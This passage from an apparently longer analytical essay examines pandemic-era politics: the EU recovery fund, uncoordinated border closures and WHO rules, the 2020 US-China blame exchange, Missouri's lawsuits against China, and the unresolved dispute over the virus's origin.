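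On 9 April finance ministers offered loans from the eurozone's rescue fund instead. The only condition was that governments spend the money on costs related to health care. Jacobin's *Italy Is Discovering that European Solidarity Doesn’t Exist* (2020) called the concession "merely symbolic". Italy would still have had to repay the loans in full, and it never took them.

Germany then changed its position, and on 18 May Chancellor Angela Merkel and Macron proposed a €500 billion fund that would make grants. On 21 July, after more than four days of talks, all 27 leaders agreed to a fund of €750 billion (in 2018 prices), with €390 billion in grants and €360 billion in loans. The Commission borrows the money on financial markets and must use the EU budget to repay the debt for the grants by 2058. Governments had to meet their last targets for the main part of the fund by the end of August 2026,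 and the Commission must make the final payments by the end of the year.

The July plan succeeded partly because it was easier to accept than coronabonds. It was a one-off with a fixed limit, it covered only new borrowing, and governments had to submit plans for reform and investment to get paid. A long slump in Italy and Spain would also have hurt German factories, which sell goods and buy parts there. The European Central Bank had been keeping Italy's borrowing costs down by buying government bonds, but on 5 May Germany's constitutional court ruled against aspects of an earlier bond-buying programme, which made it riskier to rely on the bank alone.

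Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden opposed grants to the end. The fund needed every member state's consent, and in return for theirs they got the grants cut from €500 billion to €390 billion and bigger discounts on their own payments to the EU budget. Supporters of the fund were self-interested too. A diplomat told Marlowe that shared debt appealed to France because its own spending was soaring, whatever it said about helping Italy.

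### Did Italians forgive the EU?

In July and August 2020, only 28% of Italians trusted the EU, the lowest share in any member state, according to AgenSIR's *Eurobarometer* (2020), a summary of the EU's own opinion survey. The EU average was 43%. Statista's *Confidence of Italian citizens in the European Union between 2018 and 2024*, which uses a different series, also shows trust at its lowest in 2020. Trust was higher before the pandemic, but still weak. The Centre for European Reform's *The EU needs to counter Italy's coronavirus-induced Euroscepticism* argues that many Italians already expected little from the EU because of the migration and eurozone crises.

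In the Eurobarometer survey of February and March 2021, 44% of Italians said they trusted the EU, up 16 points (Euronews, *European trust in EU hits highest levels in more than a decade*, 2021). In spring 2025, 49% said so, compared with 34% who trusted the national government (La Rocca, *Italians trust EU institutions more than their own government*, 2025).

The recovery fund is the obvious explanation for the jump, and Statista attributes the rise in its own series to it. Italians would have been responding to the expectation of money, because Italy received none from the main part of the fund until August 2021. Another possible explanation is that Italians warmed to the EU because they liked Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank who became prime minister just as the 2021 survey began. Satisfaction with the EU's pandemic measures can hardly be the cause, since 49% of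 Europeans in that survey were unhappy with them.

### Shared institutions or shared interests?

The EU's institutions may have repaired the damage its governments had done. Or the member countries might have reconciled anyway because they depended on each other so heavily, especially once there was money to spend and China was exporting masks again.

Like EU members, the United States, Canada and Mexico depend on each other's factories, but they have no common executive that can threaten to take them to court. The American export rule of April 2020 applied to Canada and Mexico for ten days before the United States exempted them, while Germany's ban applied to its EU neighbours for 15 days. This suggests that dependence alone can get a ban lifted at least as quickly as dependence combined with a legal threat.

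The American exemption covered only the country's two neighbours, however, and Jamaican hospitals had to apply for permission. The EU rule entitled Malta to the same treatment as France, whether or not Malta had anything to offer in return. The EU's institutions seem to have added this equal entitlement, and they did so where the Commission had real powers. The Commission could regulate exports by itself, and did so within two weeks of the German ban. In health and civil protection it could only invite governments to take part, and it produced very little in time. The recovery fund depended on both national interest and EU institutions. Germany's interest in its neighbours' economies explains why it was willing to pay, but without an EU budget and a Commission able to borrow, the 27 governments would have had to invent a way to finance the fund during a recession.

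EU governments later let the Commission negotiate vaccine contracts for all of them. According to The Brussels Times' *The European Commission improved the procurement of vaccines during the pandemic*, the auditors found that it secured enough doses, but that it started later than Britain and the United States and that most of its contracts had no specific terms for supply failures. In September 2021 the Commission set up the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a department that tracks supplies and can buy them. Under a 2022 law, governments that buy a product jointly can agree not to negotiate for it separately, which deals with the worst flaw of the 2020 mask tender.

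None of this requires a government to give up masks it already holds. The auditors noted in their report on vaccine buying that the Commission had no plans to test its new purchasing system with exercises, and recommended that it do so. In 2024 they still thought it was too early to call the EU fully prepared for a major health emergency (IEU Monitoring, 2024).

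## Border closures made without coordination

Governments restricted the movement of people even faster than the movement of masks. *The adoption of international travel measures during the first year* (Grépin, Song and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 11,431 international travel measures that countries and territories adopted in 2020. More than 60% of WHO's 194 member states had adopted at least one before WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, and all of them had by 18 March. Many early measures were mild, such as temperature checks at airports, but about 56% of member states completely closed their land, sea or air borders at some point in the year. Among low-income countries, which were slower to start testing travellers, the share was almost 80%.

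### Article 43 and WHO's advice

Under Article 43 of the International Health Regulations, a government that goes further than WHO recommends needs scientific grounds, must choose the mildest measure that gives an "appropriate" level of protection, and must review it within three months. The Regulations leave the level of protection largely to the government, so one that wants no cases at all can justify almost any closure as the mildest measure that meets its goal. *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* (Lee et al., 2021) calls the criteria "somewhat malleable" for COVID-19, since the evidence was limited and changed quickly.

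On 30 January WHO advised against any restriction on travel or trade. It argued that restrictions may slow a disease but do not stop it, and that they harm economies and delay medical supplies. In late February it conceded that a country with few international connections might gain time to prepare by restricting travel at the start of an outbreak.

Governments did not always follow WHO's advice when their health officials passed it on. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) describes a meeting in Oman on 3 February at which Seif Al-Abri, the health ministry's head of disease surveillance, told a government committee that WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. Half an hour after he left, he learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China.

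Few governments gave WHO their reasons for restricting travel. In early February 2020, WHO knew of 72 states restricting travel, but only 23 had officially reported it. WHO does not publish these reports, so Grépin and colleagues had to work mainly from a database built on press coverage. Other counts vary with the definition used. The International Organization for Migration listed 174 countries, territories and areas with travel restrictions by 23 March, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*.

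Governments had ignored WHO's travel advice before. During the West African Ebola epidemic, 43 of 187 states barred foreigners who had recently been in a badly affected country, and another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions (Rhymer and Speare, 2016, *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*). Grépin and colleagues also cite an American study in which people generally supported travel restrictions, though less so once they understood WHO's position.

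WHO's warnings may have encouraged border closures. Worsnop and colleagues (2022), in *The unintended consequences of information provision*, found that governments' border restrictions followed the timing of WHO's pandemic announcement even after allowing for media attention and new cases. Only six member states had fully closed a border before the announcement, but nearly 35% had done so within a month of it.

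### The American bans on China and Europe

On 31 January 2020 President Trump barred most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days, effective 2 February. American citizens, permanent residents and their close relatives could still enter, and only those who had been in Hubei faced mandatory quarantine. The New York Times reported in April that nearly 40,000 people had flown in from China in the two months after the ban began.

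The ban on Europe was more abrupt. In a televised address on the evening of 11 March, Trump announced that the United States would suspend travel from Europe for 30 days, starting two days later. He wrongly said that the ban would also cover trade and cargo, and corrected this that night. The ban applied to foreigners who had recently been in the Schengen area, whose members were also starting to close their borders to one another. Britain and Ireland were exempt for a few days. European Union leaders complained that Washington had acted "unilaterally and without consultation".

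Many Americans in Europe feared they would not get home and bought whatever seats they could find. Officials directed arriving travellers to 13 airports for health checks. On 14 March travellers stood for hours in packed halls at Chicago O'Hare and other airports, where a respiratory virus could spread easily, but nobody knows how many were infected there.

The ban also came too late to keep the virus out. Gonzalez-Reiche and colleagues (2020) sequenced viruses from patients in New York and traced the city's early outbreak mainly to introductions from Europe. They found signs of undetected spread before mid-February, when American restrictions still applied only to China.

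### Did closures slow the virus?

*The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (Chinazzi et al., 2020), the best-known early estimate, examined China's ban on travel out of Wuhan. It used a computer model that divides the world into more than 3,200 local populations linked by flights and commuting, and fitted the model to cases that had appeared outside China. In the model, the ban delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, because infected people had already reached other cities, but it cut the number of cases exported to other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. A simulated 90% cut in all travel to and from mainland China had only a modest effect unless people also reduced transmission within their communities by at least half.

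An 80% cut sounds like more than a modest effect, but an epidemic that is growing exponentially makes up the difference quickly. If infections double every *T* days and a fraction *f* of the usual infected travellers still arrive, then

delay ≈ *T* × log₂(1/*f*)

If cases doubled every four days, for example, stopping 80% of infected travellers would delay the epidemic by about nine days, and stopping 99% would delay it by about 27 days.

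Cutting infected arrivals has a very different effect if the virus is already dying out locally. If each infected person infects 0.8 others on average, each imported case leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 infections, including the traveller's own, before the chain ends. An 80% cut in infected arrivals therefore permanently prevents 80% of the infections they would have caused.

To assess which countries could benefit from closing their borders, Russell and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19*, estimated how many infected travellers would have reached each country and compared that with new infections at home. If people had flown as much in May 2020 as in May 2019, imported cases would have made up more than 10% of new infections in 102 of 136 countries. In September 2020, with travel reduced, the share was below 1% in 44 of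 162 countries, where stopping the remaining travellers would have done little to reduce infections.

Most of the evidence on travel measures comes from models. A rapid review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found 62 studies of these measures, 49 of them modelling studies (Burns et al., 2021). Most suggested that restricting travel helped, but the reviewers had little confidence in the size of the benefit. Grépin and colleagues summarise this and other reviews, and conclude that early measures applied to all travellers worked best, especially quarantine combined with testing, and that screening for symptoms caught few infected people.

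New Zealand and Taiwan are the strongest examples in favour of closing borders early. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the earliest measure in Grépin and colleagues' data. It barred most foreigners from 19 March and quarantined arrivals for 14 days. By the end of 2020 it had recorded seven COVID-19 deaths among more than 23 million people, without ordering a general lockdown. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March, when it had 28 confirmed cases, and locked down a week later. It then went 102 days without a known case of local transmission, and had recorded 25 deaths by the end of the year.

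Taiwan and New Zealand are both islands with few points of entry, which made strict border control possible but did not guarantee it. Britain is also such an island, but it had far more arrivals, left its borders largely open that spring and suffered one of Europe's worst first waves. Border control was only part of the reason for Taiwan and New Zealand's success. Taiwan also traced contacts efficiently, and New Zealand's lockdown stopped the chains of infection already inside the country. This fits the arithmetic above. Closing a border can keep a disease out for a long time if the country also controls it at home, so WHO's claim that restrictions only slow a disease was too sweeping.

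### Would coordinated closures have worked better?

New Zealand and Taiwan closed their borders without an international agreement. Their success shows that closures can work, but it does not rule out a benefit from coordination. There is much less evidence on whether a coordinated closure would have done better.

In theory, coordinating border closures should help somewhat, because a traveller can carry the virus through a third country that has no restrictions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 infected arrivals come straight from the affected country and 20 come through others. A complete ban on the affected country stops 80, which gives a delay of nine days at the doubling time used above. If the other countries restrict travel at the same time and only 5 of the remaining 20 get through, the delay grows to about 17 days. Governments did leave this gap. When WHO announced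 a pandemic, more than 80% of member states had measures aimed at China, but almost none had any against Italy, Iran or South Korea until the last week of February.

Even with coordination, governments might still have overlooked Italy, because they did not know how far the virus had spread there. A joint ban on travel from China alone would have repeated the mistake. Agreement also takes time. If every government had waited for WHO's approval, Taiwan, which WHO did not admit as a member, would have kept its borders open in February.

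The nearest quantitative evidence concerns lockdowns rather than border closures. *Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe* (Ruktanonchai et al., 2020) used mobile phone data to model movement between European countries. It found that synchronised lockdowns could end local transmission across the continent with half as many lockdown periods as unsynchronised ones. This supports coordination between closely connected countries that are all trying to eliminate the virus, but many countries were not trying to do so in 2020.

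The stronger argument for coordination is that it could have reduced the disruption that border closures caused. David Heymann, an epidemiologist, told Eaton and Humphreys that travel and trade restrictions had significantly affected deliveries of protective equipment and ventilators, and had kept experts from reaching countries that needed help with testing and contact tracing. Governments could have agreed in advance to let cargo and health workers through, and to give travellers enough notice to avoid scenes like those at O'Hare, without having to admit more infected tourists.

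### The price of reporting an outbreak

The Regulations depend on a bargain in which governments report outbreaks early and others limit their restrictions in return. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (2026) describes how this bargain failed in early 2020, first through apparent delays in Chinese reporting and then through a wave of border closures. Each failure makes the other more likely, because the prospect of closures gives governments a reason not to report outbreaks, and a government that doesn't trust others to report has a reason to close its border at the first rumour.

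Let *B* be what a government gains by reporting early, such as foreign help and a faster response. Let *C* be the cost if other countries close their borders to it, and *p* the probability that they do. The government gains from reporting if

*B* > *pC*

Suppose *B* is 20 and *C* is 100. If closures are unlikely, with *p* at 0.1, the expected cost is 10, which is less than *B*, so the government should report. If closures are nearly certain, with *p* at 0.9, the expected cost is 90 and the government does better to say nothing. The expected cost equals *B* when *p* is 0.2.

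This version assumes that a government can avoid border closures by staying silent, but someone else may discover the outbreak and other governments may close their borders anyway. If that happens with probability *q*, reporting adds only (*p* − *q*) × *C* to the expected cost. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.8, the added cost is 10, and reporting is again the better choice. Good surveillance elsewhere can therefore make a government more likely to report an outbreak, even if nobody promises to keep borders open.

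South Africa's report of the Omicron variant is a hard test of the simple formula. Its scientists announced the variant on 25 November 2021, and WHO named it Omicron the next day. Forman and Habibi (2022) recount in *Revisiting the legality of travel restrictions under international law during COVID-19* that governments began to ban travel from South Africa and other African states within hours of the naming. Britain had already announced its ban on the evening of 25 November. After nearly two years of such closures, South Africans had good reason to expect more, and the summer tourist season was about to start. With *p* close to 1, the formula predicts that South Africa would have stayed silent unless the benefit of early reporting exceeded the total harm from the closures.

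The extended version of the formula fits South Africa's case better. Laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had found the same variant, so secrecy would have gained South Africa a few days at most. The formula also treats a country as a single decision-maker. The scientists who sequenced the virus routinely shared their data and did not depend on tourism for their income. In Wuhan in December 2019, by contrast, local officials could silence doctors, and no foreign laboratory had a sample. But those officials may have feared their superiors more than foreign travel bans.

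The Omicron bans protected other countries very little. Dutch scientists soon found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa announced its discovery, and Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December because Omicron was already spreading there. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Tulio de Oliveira, one of the scientists who had identified the variant, warned that cancelled flights could leave his laboratory short of the chemicals it needed to track Omicron.

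One prompt report does not prove that the fear of closures is harmless, because outbreaks that governments manage to hide are never counted. The harm from the Omicron bans may appear only when another government has to decide whether to report an outbreak. Early warning is a public good, and closures discourage countries from providing it. Each government that closes its border gets all of the protection but bears only a small share of the damage if the next outbreak is kept secret.

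### What the amended Regulations change

The 2024 amendments, which came into force on 19 September 2025, do little to address this problem. Governments had submitted more than 300 proposals, including several to limit their own freedom under Article 43. A country facing restrictions could already ask the government responsible to consult with it. The only change they adopted to Article 43 lets the country make that request through WHO's Director-General, who can help the two sides talk.

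Other changes may slightly raise the benefit of reporting. WHO must now help countries obtain medical products in an emergency, and a new mechanism will coordinate funding but has no fund itself. Common standards for digital health certificates should spare travellers some of the confusion of 2020. A committee of member states, which had to meet by September 2026, will discuss how the Regulations are carried out but cannot penalise countries.

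The new, higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", could even make sudden border closures more likely. Gian Luca Burci, the former WHO legal counsel, complained to Eaton and Humphreys in 2020 that WHO's all-or-nothing alarm provoked knee-jerk responses, and he wanted a graded system. Member states rejected an earlier, lower alert and added the higher one. If governments close borders when they hear the word "pandemic", as Worsnop and colleagues' results suggest, they may do so again when WHO declares a pandemic emergency.

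Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they first needed their parliaments' approval. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political objections. The American rejection reversed an earlier position, since US proposals in January 2022 had started the revision. The Trump administration said the amendments violated American sovereignty, according to The Brussels Times' *USA rejects WHO amendments to combat pandemics*.

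Germany seems to have accepted the amendments since then, because WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization* does not list it among the states that rejected them. The update counts 184 of 197 parties under the new text. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected an earlier change to the timetable, so the new rules were not due to take effect for them until 19 September 2026. The United States remains under the older text, which does not provide for a "pandemic emergency".

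## The exchange of blame between Washington and Beijing in 2020

On 24 January 2020, the day after Wuhan locked down, President Trump thanked China's leader, Xi Jinping, on Twitter and praised his country's "efforts and transparency". Eight months later he told the UN General Assembly to hold China accountable for having "unleashed this plague onto the world". He was judging much the same Chinese conduct both times, but by September about 200,000 Americans had died and the presidential election was six weeks away. Chinese officials had their own early failures to explain at home, and each government found it useful to blame the other.

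### From praise to accusation

Trump had reasons to be polite when he thanked Xi in January. He had signed the Phase One trade agreement nine days earlier, and he knew that an outbreak in China could hurt the American economy in an election year, according to The Standard's *Wary of treading on China Trump offers rosy take on virus threat*. But a State Department official said the same day that Washington still had concerns about Beijing's handling of the outbreak, according to the South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump thanks Xi Jinping for efforts to contain deadly coronavirus*.

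American officials became openly critical of China in early March. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo began to use the term "Wuhan virus", which the Chinese foreign ministry called "despicable", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2020). On 11 March Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, said that a Chinese cover-up had probably delayed the world's response by two months.

Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded on Twitter the next day. He posted a video of the CDC's director saying that some Americans who died of COVID-19 might have gone untested, and added, "It might be US army who brought the epidemic to Wuhan." A few hours later he shared an article from a conspiracy website. Stanford University's *Virality Project (China)* traces the suggestion partly to American military personnel attending a sports event in Wuhan in October 2019. Zhao had no evidence that any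 of them had carried the virus, and untested deaths in America in 2020 could not show that they had.

On 13 March the State Department summoned the Chinese ambassador, Cui Tiankai, and accused Beijing of trying to deflect criticism. Trump was still praising China's "data sharing", according to ABC News' *US-China tensions intensify over comments American military might have brought coronavirus*. On 16 March he wrote "Chinese Virus" in a tweet about help for airlines.

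When reporters challenged the phrase, Trump said he had named the virus after the place it came from because China had falsely blamed the American military. Zhao similarly said on 7 April that his tweets were a response to American politicians who had stigmatised China. Both men could point to a real provocation. But Chinese officials did not all agree with Zhao. Cui had called theories about military laboratories "crazy" in February and stood by that in March.

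### The expulsion of journalists

The two governments were also restricting each other's journalists, in a dispute that predated the argument over the virus. In February the State Department began to treat five Chinese state news organisations as foreign missions, a legal category that includes embassies. China expelled three Wall Street Journal reporters the next day, citing the headline of an opinion article that called the country "the real sick man of Asia". On 2 March Washington limited the state outlets to 100 Chinese employees in the United States, down from about 160.

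On 17 March, the day after Trump's tweet, China told American citizens at The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post to hand in any press credentials that expired in 2020. They had ten days to do so, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *China expels at least 13 US journalists in retaliatory move* (2020). China also barred them from working in Hong Kong and Macau. The foreign ministry called this "legitimate and justified self-defense", as DW's *China expels 13 US journalists* (2020) reported.

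The American limit affected more people than the Chinese order, but those people worked for Chinese state media. The Chinese order removed independent reporters who could have checked either government's account of events in Wuhan. In May the United States cut most Chinese journalists' visas to 90 days, and the two governments did not agree to relax their restrictions until November 2021.

### The lull and the American campaign

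The argument over the virus had meanwhile eased. Trump told Fox News on 24 March that he would stop making so much of the phrase "Chinese virus". He and Xi spoke by phone three days later, and he wrote afterwards that they were "working closely together". The United States badly needed Chinese masks. On 29 March the first flight of a FEMA-funded airlift brought protective equipment from Shanghai to New York.

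The lull lasted less than three weeks. By mid-April the United States had recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. On 14 April Trump said he would halt funding for WHO, accusing it of taking China's assurances "at face value". A CNN reporter reminded him of his own praise for Chinese transparency, according to Snopes' *Did Trump Praise China for Its ‘Transparency’ on COVID-19?*

Three days later a consulting firm run by Brett O'Donnell, a Republican strategist, completed a 57-page memo for the party's Senate candidates. Its main advice was "don't defend Trump, other than the China travel ban–attack China". Candidates could say that American health officials had acted late because China lied about the extent of the virus, as Cole recounts in *Sullivan picks up on GOP campaign memo to attack China*. That excuse works for delays before 20 January, when Chinese experts confirmed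 that the virus passed between people, but not for delays in February. Trump's campaign was furious and warned that candidates who failed to defend him would suffer for it, according to The Week's *Trump campaign slams Senate GOP for memo advising candidates 'don't defend Trump'*.

Democrats were also attacking their opponents over China. Party officials planned to argue that Trump had "rolled over" for Beijing to protect his trade deal, according to Axios' *Democrats lay out rebuttal to Trump attacks on Biden over China* (2020). Neither party's memo explains why Trump first blamed China in March, but once both parties were campaigning this way, candidates had little to gain by calling for cooperation. The Republican memo was also useful to Beijing, and Xinhua, China's state news agency, described it in detail in *Memo reveals anti-China strategy for Republican candidates* (2020).

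### What each government kept from its own people

Both governments misled their citizens while accusing each other of dishonesty. On 14 January, Ma Xiaowei, the head of China's National Health Commission, told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS and that the virus might be spreading between people. The public heard no similar warning for six days. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents describing the teleconference. The Chinese government's official account of its response, *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*, published in June, presents the government's reporting as open and timely. It mentions the teleconference, but mainly as a discussion of how uncertain the situation was.

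Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom local officials had accused of spreading rumours, died of COVID-19 on 7 February. Many people mourned him online, and some demanded freedom of speech. According to directives that The New York Times and ProPublica obtained, censors told news sites not to send alerts about his death and social media companies to gradually remove his name from their lists of trending topics. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab tested censorship by sending text from news reports through group chats on WeChat, China's main messaging service. They found 516 blocked keyword combinations about the virus between 1 January and 15 February, some of them neutral references to government policy. In March, after an official inquiry, the Wuhan police withdrew their reprimand of Li and apologised to his family.

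The censors were more tolerant of Zhao's tweets. China blocks Twitter, but by noon the next day a hashtag about his posts had 4.7 million views on Weibo, a Chinese equivalent, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese foreign ministry spokesman tweets claim US military brought coronavirus to Wuhan*. The Associated Press and the Digital Forensic Research Lab later counted 314 million views of such hashtags. The government chose to let Zhao's suggestion spread, whether or not anyone had told him to make it.

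Trump's public statements about the virus also differed from what he said in private. On 7 February he told the journalist Bob Woodward that it travelled through the air and was deadlier than a severe flu. The same day he tweeted that the virus would "hopefully" weaken and then be "gone" as the weather warmed, as Keatinge (2020) reported in *U.S. Working ‘Closely’ With China on Virus Response, Trump Says*. In late February he predicted that American cases would soon be close to zero. On 19 March he told Woodward that he had always wanted to play the virus down to avoid a panic. Woodward did not publish the interviews until September.

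Chinese secrecy did more harm abroad than Trump's playing down of the virus, because in mid-January foreign governments had no other source for what Ma Xiaowei, the head of China's National Health Commission, was telling his colleagues by teleconference. By February scientists had published much of what Trump was playing down, and American health officials sometimes contradicted him. China's leaders were quicker to act at home, however. They locked down Wuhan nine days after the teleconference, while Trump kept playing the virus down for more than a month.

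### The laboratory claim and the United Nations

On 3 May Pompeo told ABC's *This Week* that there was "enormous evidence" that the outbreak had begun in a Wuhan laboratory, but he did not publish any. Three days earlier, the office that oversees American intelligence had said that the agencies were still examining whether the outbreak began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. On 6 May Pompeo acknowledged that the United States was not certain. A Chinese spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said that he could not present evidence because he had none.

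Pompeo's accusation was more reasonable than Zhao's. Intelligence agencies were seriously considering a research-related incident in Wuhan, while nobody had evidence that American soldiers brought the virus there. But Pompeo presented an open question as nearly settled, which made it harder for Chinese officials to let investigators in without appearing to concede that he was right.

In his UN speech on 22 September, Trump said that China had stopped domestic travel while letting flights leave the country and "infect the world". This was misleading, because the Wuhan lockdown stopped both domestic and international flights from the city, while other Chinese cities kept both. Xi, who had recorded his speech in advance, warned against politicising the pandemic but did not name the United States. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, answered Trump more directly at a Security Council meeting two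 days later. He told the Americans "enough is enough" and asked why a country with such advanced medicine had the most cases and deaths.

### Public opinion and anti-Asian hostility

Americans' opinion of China worsened sharply. In Pew Research Center telephone surveys of about 1,000 adults, 47% had an unfavourable view of the country in 2018, 60% in 2019 and 73% in the summer of 2020. Half of that increase came before the pandemic, during the trade war. Trump's language may not have caused the rest, because unfavourable views rose even more in Britain (by 19 points in a year), where ministers avoided phrases like "Chinese virus". Public opinion abroad was critical of both governments. Across 14 countries that Pew surveyed that summer, a median of 61% thought China had handled the outbreak badly, and 84% thought the United States had.

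A team at the University of California San Diego repeatedly surveyed people in China online. Respondents' average rating of the United States fell from 5.77 out of 10 in June 2019 to 4.77 in May 2020, while their trust in China's central government rose from 8.23 to 8.87. They may have been reluctant to criticise their own government, but that was as true in 2019, so it cannot easily explain the rise. By May 2020 they could see that China had suppressed its outbreak and the United States had not, which may have affected them more than anything officials said.

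Asian Americans suffered some of the clearest harm. The FBI recorded 279 anti-Asian hate crimes in 2020, up from 158 in 2019, and many victims never go to the police. Hswen and colleagues (2021) studied nearly 1.3 million Twitter hashtags from 9 to 23 March 2020. They classed half of those appearing with #chinesevirus as anti-Asian, compared with a fifth of those appearing with #covid19. People who were already hostile may have preferred #chinesevirus, so the difference doesn't show that the phrase made anyone hostile.

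Cao, Lindo and Zhong (2023) came closer to testing cause and effect by comparing reports of anti-Asian incidents before and after Trump's first "Chinese virus" tweets. Reports rose far more in counties he had won in 2016 than in those he had lost. The study put the extra increase at 4,000%, which is so large partly because such reports had been rare. Trump's words probably made matters worse, but they did not start the rise in anti-Asian bias. Darling-Hammond and colleagues (2020) analysed tests of how readily about 339,000 non-Asian Americans had associated Asian Americans with being foreign since 2007. This bias had been declining for years but began to rise on 8 March, eight days before Trump's tweets, after conservative media had started using similar terms.

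### The lawsuits against China

Americans have filed almost 30 lawsuits against China over the pandemic since 13 March 2020, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Covid Lawsuits Against China*. Their main obstacle is sovereign immunity, the principle that one country's courts do not judge another country's government. American law makes an exception for wrongs by a foreign state, but only if both the conduct and the injury happened in the United States, which excludes a cover-up in Wuhan. Another exception covers a foreign state's commercial activity if it has a direct effect in the United States.

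Missouri's attorney general, Eric Schmitt, sued nine Chinese defendants on 21 April 2020, four days after the Republican memo. They included the national government, the Communist Party and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory that studies coronaviruses. A district court dismissed the whole case in 2022. In 2024 an appeals court revived only the claim that China had hoarded protective equipment, because it considered the alleged hoarding a commercial activity. Missouri's claims about how China had handled the outbreak remained barred.

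Missouri then argued that the hoarding broke antitrust law, which lets a successful plaintiff collect three times its losses. None of the defendants appeared in court, so nobody challenged the state's expert (*Missouri v PRC*, 2025). Judge Stephen Limbaugh accepted losses of about $8 billion, mostly tax revenue that Missouri would supposedly lose between 2020 and 2051, and tripled them to about $24.5 billion. Losses that large are hard to reconcile with the small, brief fall in Chinese mask exports that Bown found. The judgment also does not settle where the virus came from or whether the alleged cover-up took place.

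Missouri will probably never collect most of the money. It can seize the Chinese government's property in the United States only if China used that property to hoard masks, and it is hard to think of any that qualifies. The rules are looser for the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but only if they do business in the United States. Schmitt's successor, Andrew Bailey, threatened to take farmland. Chinese interests own about 44,000 acres in Missouri, but it is unclear whether any of that land belongs to the defendants, according to The Independent's *Missouri plans to seize assets to make China pay a $24.5 billion* (2025). Mississippi, which won a default judgment of more than $25 billion in November 2025, faces the same problem, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025).

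In April 2025 the Wuhan city government, the institute and the academy sued Missouri and three of its current and former attorneys general for defamation. They want an apology and about 356 billion yuan ($53 billion). A Wuhan court had begun hearing the case by early November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026).

China has also begun to contest the American case, which it had previously ignored. Hubei province and the academy hired the law firm White & Case to ask Limbaugh to throw out his judgment, according to Chiang Rai Times' *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm to Fight $24.5 Billion COVID-19 Ruling* (2026). Missouri's lawyers say the request is years too late. If Limbaugh reopens the case, Missouri may have to defend its $8 billion estimate against an opponent for the first time.

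## Why the dispute over the virus's origin could not be settled

No court or inquiry has established where the virus came from. Investigators take two explanations seriously. One is spillover, in which an animal infected a person outside a research setting, perhaps at the Huanan market. The other is a research-related incident, in which someone caught the virus while collecting samples from bats or working in a laboratory. Such an incident could have involved a natural virus rather than an engineered one. The records most likely to settle the question are in China, and the Chinese government has little reason to give them to a rival that already accuses it of causing the pandemic.

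### The evidence for each explanation

The best evidence that the virus spilled over from animals comes from the Huanan market in Wuhan. Worobey and colleagues (2022) mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019 and found that they clustered around the market, including the homes of people with no known link to it. Chinese scientists swabbed the market in early 2020 and found traces of the virus in the part where traders had sold live animals. Some of those swabs also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus and pass it on. But nobody has found an infected animal, and the raccoon dogs were gone before anyone tested them. Critics add that doctors first looked for patients with a link to the market, which may have exaggerated the cluster, and that an infected visitor could have started the outbreak there.

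The case for a research-related incident starts with the location of the outbreak. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses, while the closest known relatives of SARS-CoV-2 come from bats more than 1,000 kilometres away, in southern China and Laos. The distance is weaker evidence than it looks, since the first SARS virus surfaced about as far from the bats that carry its relatives. In 2018 the institute was also a partner in an American grant proposal that included adding furin cleavage sites to bat coronaviruses. These sites are short stretches of the spike protein that help a virus enter human cells, and SARS-CoV-2 has one, unlike its closest known relatives. But the Pentagon's research agency rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the institute did the work anyway. American intelligence agencies reported in 2023 that they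 had no indication the institute held the virus, or a close ancestor of it, before the pandemic.

A few kinds of evidence could settle the dispute. A near-identical virus in the institute's freezer lists or notebooks from 2019 would make a research-related incident very hard to deny. An older branch of the virus in stored samples from a farm that supplied the market would do the same for spillover. Sequences from the earliest patients would help show when and where the virus began to spread. WHO (2025) has asked China for hundreds of these sequences, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories, but China has provided none of this.

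### Two inquiries by WHO

In 2020, after Australia called for an independent inquiry, the World Health Assembly asked WHO to study the virus's origin. WHO needed China's permission, and China agreed only to a joint study, in which Chinese scientists would make up half the team and co-write the conclusions. The foreign experts spent four weeks in China in January and February 2021, including two weeks in quarantine.

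In its March report, the team rated spillover through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". It had little evidence for the second rating. The experts had visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology for a few hours and talked to its staff, but they had not audited its records. Some complained that they had received summaries of the early cases instead of the raw data. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said on the day of publication that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation.

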